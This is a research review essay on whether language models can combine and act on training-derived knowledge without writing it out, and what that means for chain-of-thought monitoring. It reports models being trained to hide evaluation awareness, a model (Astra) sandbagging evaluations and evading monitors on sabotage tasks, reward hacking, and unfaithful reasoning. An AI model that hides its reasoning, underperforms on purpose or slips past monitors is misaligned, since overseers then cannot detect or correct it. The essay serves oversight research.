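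The model then had to say which country City 50337 is in, or what people commonly eat there. It consistently beat the baseline without any written reasoning. To answer the food question, it had to get from City 50337 to Paris and from Paris to French food, though it had never seen a statement that City 50337 is Paris. The food question resembles the one about Nadia and Scala.

The team ran similar tests with mathematical functions. After training on examples such as *f*(19) = 6, the model could sometimes state that *f* divides by 3 and rounds down, and could work backwards from an output to an input. It failed to learn some functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both.

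Without writing, a model can combine thousands of distances but cannot combine two facts about Russ and Hay, likely because it combined the distances during training. A single idea, that City 50337 is Paris, makes all the distances easier to predict, so training rewards the model for finding it. Working out where Russ's spouse was born doesn't make the separate facts about Russ and Hay any easier to predict.

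A further test supports this explanation. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned on them, again without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed on the cities. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably inferred the answer during training rather than piecing it together from memorized distances when asked. They caution that they chose the tasks to suit fine-tuning and did little to help the model that had the documents in its prompt.

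This evidence shows that written reasoning is unnecessary in such cases, but it doesn't show how much written reasoning would help. It also concerns scattered observations, while the Pangolin documents stated a rule outright.

### Does more reasoning strengthen or weaken a taught belief?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) directly varied the amount of written reasoning, but it measured models' stated beliefs rather than their behavior. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes many documents that treat a false claim as true and another model trains on them. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

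They taught Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, six false claims and asked it open-ended questions about them. They had it think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering. They also tried three other ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. In every case they told it to think critically and look for contradictions with other things it knew.

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model stated the false claim. In one case it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F. If it reached an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer.

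The questions were about the claims themselves, which made this a test of the direct route, and the belief was already present without reasoning steps. The experiment tested whether reasoning would undo the belief, so it provides little evidence about whether a model needs reasoning to apply a belief to a situation that doesn't mention it.

The same paper tests such situations with Llama 3.3 70B. When asked to write software for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe, the model usually used the false temperature. It also used that temperature in rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, where a hotter oven wears out sooner. These are actions, and some are several steps removed from the claim. But a long piece of code or a worked estimate gives the model room to write down intermediate steps, so we can't tell from the scores what it recalled immediately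 and what it worked out as it wrote.

### From written reasoning to habit

In the Pangolin experiments, the model is told which chatbot to imitate. A harder case is a model that has to recognize its own situation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about the "X100" models of a fictional company, Guild AI. According to the documents, X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them.

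To follow the rule, the model has to connect three things: it is an X100, the prompt is a test, and X100 models add § in tests. After training on the documents, it added § when it judged that a prompt was a test. But before adding it, the model usually reasoned at length about whether the prompt was a test and whether to add the symbol.

This matches what the two-hop results predict for the composition route. It doesn't prove that the model needed the reasoning, because a model trained to think before answering tends to write about anything relevant. To test whether the reasoning was necessary, one would have to stop the model from reasoning and see whether the symbol disappeared.

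Donnelly and colleagues trained the model further so that it would keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. They collected answers in which the model had used the symbol correctly, had another model remove the discussion of tests from the reasoning, and trained on the edited versions. The table shows the results on three standard benchmarks, in percent. The trained model's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) identified it as an X100.

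| Benchmark | Original model mentions that the question looks like a test | Trained model mentions it | Trained model adds § |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 | 17.0 | 99.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.0 | 20.0 | 99.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 44.5 | 11.0 | 63.2 |

On MMLU and TruthfulQA, about four out of five answers still had the symbol, even though the reasoning no longer remarked on the test question.

However, the documents alone did not produce this result. The further training showed the model many test questions followed by §, so it could learn to link the two without using the rule about X100 models. It may have combined the separate facts at first and later come to rely on this direct link. This reading fits the results without a system prompt, where the model still added the symbol to 90.8% of MMLU answers although nothing told it that it was an X100.

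The model still had trouble recognizing evaluations on other prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the symbol to only 5.0% of answers. This rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also described the conversation as an evaluation, so the model had evidently kept the rule but had not treated the requests as a test. However, on one set of tasks in which the model acts as an agent, this kind of description raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

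The reinforcement learning experiment with Pangolin followed a similar pattern. In both cases, the model learned a behavior from statements but showed it only sometimes or only after reasoning, and later training on the behavior itself made it routine. The written reasoning may therefore be most informative before the behavior becomes routine.

Other work cited by Donnelly and colleagues has mixed results. A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. A 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Deckenbach and colleagues reported in 2026 that knowledge about evaluations acquired in training may make models behave more safely even when they never mention being evaluated. If that finding holds up, it comes closest of the three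 to showing that a learned statement can change a model's behavior without appearing in what the model writes.

### What a direct test would look like

A better experiment would train a model only on documents, with no demonstrations of the behavior. It would then vary whether the prompt names the assistant and the situation or leaves the model to work them out, and whether the model reasons in writing or answers at once. A behavior such as adding § at the very start of the answer would work well, because the model couldn't use its own earlier text as a reminder.

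The experiment would also need a version with the rule in the prompt. If the model followed the rule there without written reasoning, but failed to follow it when it had learned the rule only in training, the problem would be recalling the rule rather than applying it.

If the two-hop results carry over, written reasoning should make little difference when the prompt names everything and a large difference when it names nothing. If the difference is small even when the prompt names nothing, then either the model can combine the statements internally or training has given it a direct link. Teaching the model a new rule about the same assistant would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that combines statements should also follow the new rule immediately.

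## What does this imply about influences that never appear in written reasoning?

The experiments in which language models fail to combine facts without writing don't guarantee that people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. Such a guarantee would require that a model can act on scattered knowledge only by writing down how the pieces fit together. At most, the experiments suggest that ordinary transformers need text for long chains of reasoning, and the text can still leave out what decided the answer.

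The hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can combine facts it learned from separate documents only by writing out the step between them.
2. Such facts can affect its behavior in complex ways only if the model combines them.
3. Any complex effect of such facts will therefore show in what the model writes.

Balesni and colleagues began their project with a similar thought. If models struggle to work out, without written reasoning, where Russ's spouse was born, they may need to write out the much longer reasoning that serious harm would require. By this argument, a model addressed as "Latent's AI assistant" would have to write "I am Pangolin" before it could follow the rule about answering in German.

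### Can models combine facts only in writing?

The premise holds for two invented facts learned from separate documents in fine-tuning, at least in the models tested so far, but it doesn't hold in general. Llama 3 8B correctly answered about a fifth of the questions that joined an invented fact to a real one, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered more than half of Greenblatt's two-hop questions about real facts.

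Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested this on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, in areas such as math, coding and strategy. They measured each model's time horizon, the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, the horizon of the leading models has doubled roughly every year for six years, and GPT-5.5's is more than three minutes. Their median forecast is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, though they call these projections very uncertain. Many of the questions presumably supply the information needed to answer them, so the horizon is a poor measure of how well models recall facts. But connecting Russ to Showing would take a person much less than three minutes.

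The design of the network also affects whether it can combine facts. Zhang's looped network, which ran the same layers twice, could combine facts that it had never practiced combining. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found the same with a block of four layers trained on 40,000 invented facts. The block learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example when they ran it two or more times, but failed completely when they ran it only once. An ordinary eight-layer network got none of these questions right. Extra loops at test time also let the looped network follow longer chains than it had seen in training, although too many loops made its answers worse.

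Looping doesn't fix every failure to combine facts. The looped network in *DiscoLoop* (2026) identified the bridge entity with near certainty, even for unpracticed facts, and had learned the second fact in the same layers, but its answers to two-hop questions about those facts were still far from perfect. Storing facts in the wrong layers therefore can't be the only cause of failure. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) concludes that looping helps a model use its stored knowledge more flexibly but doesn't help it store more.

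### Looping in a commercial model

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

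As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, looping adds computation before each word, just as extra layers do, and the model can still write out its reasoning. Kahn's article goes too far in describing looped models as writing nothing in ordinary language except the final answer. A model that computes more before each word may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model.

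The amount of unwritten computation therefore matters more than whether the network loops. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* presents this as reassuring, but a factor of two may not be small. The post cites a rough estimate that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles a model's time horizon without written reasoning. On that estimate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. According to the post, the estimate is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

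Greenblatt raised a different concern, that OpenAI's statement would also be true if the company could easily increase the number of loops later. The post notes that academic evidence is mixed on whether more loops would help. One model with 3.5 billion parameters used an average of 32 loops in training, but the largest published looped model uses only two.

A limit on loops per word also works only if the first loop on a new word cannot read what the last loop produced for earlier words. Otherwise, a long chain of reasoning could continue across words that have nothing to do with it.

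### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models, called continuous thought models, replace the written steps altogether. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) explains that such a model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, straight back in as the next input, instead of writing a word and reading it on the next pass. Special markers show where this stretch begins and ends, and then the model writes its answer. In principle, the model could feed a vector for Hay into its bottom layer, much as it would a written "Hay", but a reader would see only "Showing".

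Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined whether a small model of this kind works through intermediate steps. They used CODI, a training method in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps, while the student produces six vectors instead, and training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to match the teacher's.

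The task was arithmetic. The model starts with the first number in the prompt, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5. The second gives the answer, 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Like Hay, the 5 is something the model needs but the prompt doesn't contain.

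On two-step problems, the model computed this middle number. The logit lens gave the number an average probability between 36% and 71% at each of the six vectors. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The last input, 4 in the example, went directly to the answer position.

On three-step problems, the team could still find both intermediate results, but with four or more steps they could reliably read only the last one or two. The divisor also mattered. Multiplying by 10 and then dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so the model can discard most of what came before. A prime divisor doesn't allow this unless the model multiplies by zero. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read. Liang and Pan conclude that the vectors work best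 when the task lets the model discard information along the way.

The study shows that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it down. This suggests a problem for oversight, because the trace of these steps faded on longer and harder problems, the ones an overseer would most want to follow. The study doesn't show that reasoning in vectors would help with Russ and Hay, because the network had only three layers by default and every number it needed was in the prompt.

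### Do complex effects require combined facts?

A simple influence can go unnoticed in a complex task. Suppose a model has read in training that a certain company's pumps are unreliable, and a user asks it for a long report comparing suppliers. Writing the report may take many steps, but biasing it against that company takes only one association. The company's name triggers that association each time it appears, so the model never has to combine two stored facts. Pangolin is similar when the prompt uses its name. Later training can also turn a rule that once needed reasoning into a habit, as probably happened with the model that learned to add § to its answers.

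The prompt can also supply part of the chain. An AI agent's prompt usually contains instructions, documents and the results of its earlier actions, and Llama could link two facts from its prompt in a single forward pass. If the prompt already includes the fact that the assistant is Pangolin, the model has to recall only the rule about German.

For this reason, Balesni and his co-authors warn against treating two-hop trivia as a stand-in for the reasoning that matters most for safety. Their examples are a model that reasons about flaws in its training rewards in order to exploit them, and a model that works out how an evaluation operates in order to pretend to be aligned. Such a model may have most of the relevant facts readily available, unlike a model asked about Russ and Hay.

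In the online discussion of the paper, the reader who defended basic experiments argued that knowing a specific way models learn differently from people shows where it is a mistake to think of a model as a weaker human. The reversal curse had changed this reader's views much more than a Google DeepMind study that tested monitoring directly. But the reader expected direct tests to become more informative as models become dangerous enough for the tests to resemble real cases. One author remained cautious because the experiment used simple questions and models behind the leading ones, and because the team had no clean explanation for the results.

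Zhang's work has since partly explained this, which strengthens the reader's case. The two-hop experiments show that influences are most likely to need writing out when they depend on two unfamiliar facts. But the experiments can't show how many of the influences we care about depend on two such facts.

### Does the writing show what decided the answer?

Even if both premises were true, readers might learn very little from the text, because a model has to write only the bridge entity. A model addressed as Latent's assistant could write "Latent's assistant is called Pangolin" and then begin its answer in German, without ever writing the rule that Pangolin responds in German. A reader who had seen the training documents would understand why the language changed, but the remark about the name would seem harmless to anyone else.

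Models also leave out things they could easily mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models mention hints in the prompt that influenced their answers. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often did not. In some settings they mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, but in others much more often.

This result concerns hints in the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure what happens with facts from training. A fact from training could be harder to catch, because a monitor can't find it by comparing the reasoning with the prompt. But a model has to recall a stored fact before using it, and writing may help with that, so the fact may be more likely to appear in the reasoning. Putting the same statement in one model's prompt and another model's training data would show which effect is larger.

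*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the problem in ordinary questions too, without planted hints. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

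Faithful reasoning can still be hard to monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work that distinguishes faithfulness from ease of monitoring, in which models appeared faithful but left out key factors. A model's reasoning may contain only true and relevant statements and still omit the one consideration a monitor needs.

### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The model may be unable to do the task without writing, which they call the necessity to think out loud, or it may usually write even when it doesn't need to, which they call a propensity. Russ and Hay are an example of necessity, and GPT-4o writing out an addition it could do at once is an example of propensity.

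Their main argument for monitoring is that an ordinary transformer needs written reasoning for sufficiently difficult tasks. They add that people can usually read this reasoning because models learn from human language. They don't claim that the written reasoning will include everything relevant. A model could write only the harmless part and do the rest internally. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

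Monitors have already caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Korbak and his co-authors say it is unclear how much of this success comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from a tendency to do so. This matters because the tendency is easier to lose. Training that rewards short or harmless-looking reasoning could weaken it, and so could a model's knowledge that someone is reading. The further training on § deliberately weakened it.

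OpenAI reported a decline of this kind in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

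Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In those tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. The company found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

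That limit would be reassuring about long, complicated plans, but less so about knowledge from training, because a learned statement that takes effect through a single association needs very little reasoning. Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper with Korbak and others, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to looping.

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

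### Reading steps that the model did not write

OpenAI's overview concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning. One option is to look for the missing steps in the network's internal states. Brauer and her co-authors tried this on the models that did better when dots or numbers followed the question. In one task, a model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80), and the team tried to recover 74 and 6 from its internal activity at the dots.

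Their method doesn't require training or knowledge of the right answers. They apply the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the network, which gives lists of likely words and numbers. They subtract the average across many questions to remove items that always score high, then add up what remains. They give the 50 highest-scoring items to another language model, the judge, which doesn't see the question or the answer, and ask it what the first model was thinking about.

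The table shows how often, in percent, this worked on questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. The last column gives the share of questions for which Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of two judges, put the right values among its top two guesses.

| What the model had to work out | Right value in the top two items | Right value named by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One recalled number | 84.8 | 94.3 |
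| Two recalled numbers | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| A recalled city or element | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| A number calculated from the prompt | 82.1 | 82.6 |

Some of the judge's success comes from clues other than the recalled numbers. When the team replaced the two numbers with random ones, the judge still named both original numbers for 39.2% of questions, presumably because the list also contained words such as "tungsten". The figures therefore overstate how clearly the numbers can be read, though an auditor might not mind, since the aim is to find out what the model was thinking about.

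The activity at the dots also affects the answer. The team copied this activity from one question to another that differed only in the recalled fact. With 100 dots, the model switched completely to the other question's answer 13% of the time. When the model got a question about the sum of two numbers wrong, both numbers were usually readable in its activity but their sum was not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which a reader could not have known from its one-word answer.

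Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed a different tool, the "Jacobian lens", which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens looks for concepts the network is ready to put into words by measuring how strongly an internal state affects what the model writes later, averaged over many contexts. The team compares these concepts to the small part of brain activity that people can report and reason with, while most processing is automatic.

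If the comparison is right, the lens should be good at finding a bridge entity that the model represents internally and bad at finding a direct association. A model that has learned to go straight from "Latent's assistant" to German may never represent Pangolin on the way, so the lens would have no intermediate step to find. Brauer's team tried a Jacobian lens on DeepSeek V3 and found the two atomic numbers and their sum in the same places as with the logit lens, with accuracy within two percentage points.

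Each of these tasks had an answer the researchers could name in advance, such as a number or a city. Brauer and her co-authors expect that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find, because no single word stands for it. They didn't test models that were trying to hide anything. Their method also needs full access to the network's internal states, so outside researchers can't use it on Astra, Gemini or Claude.
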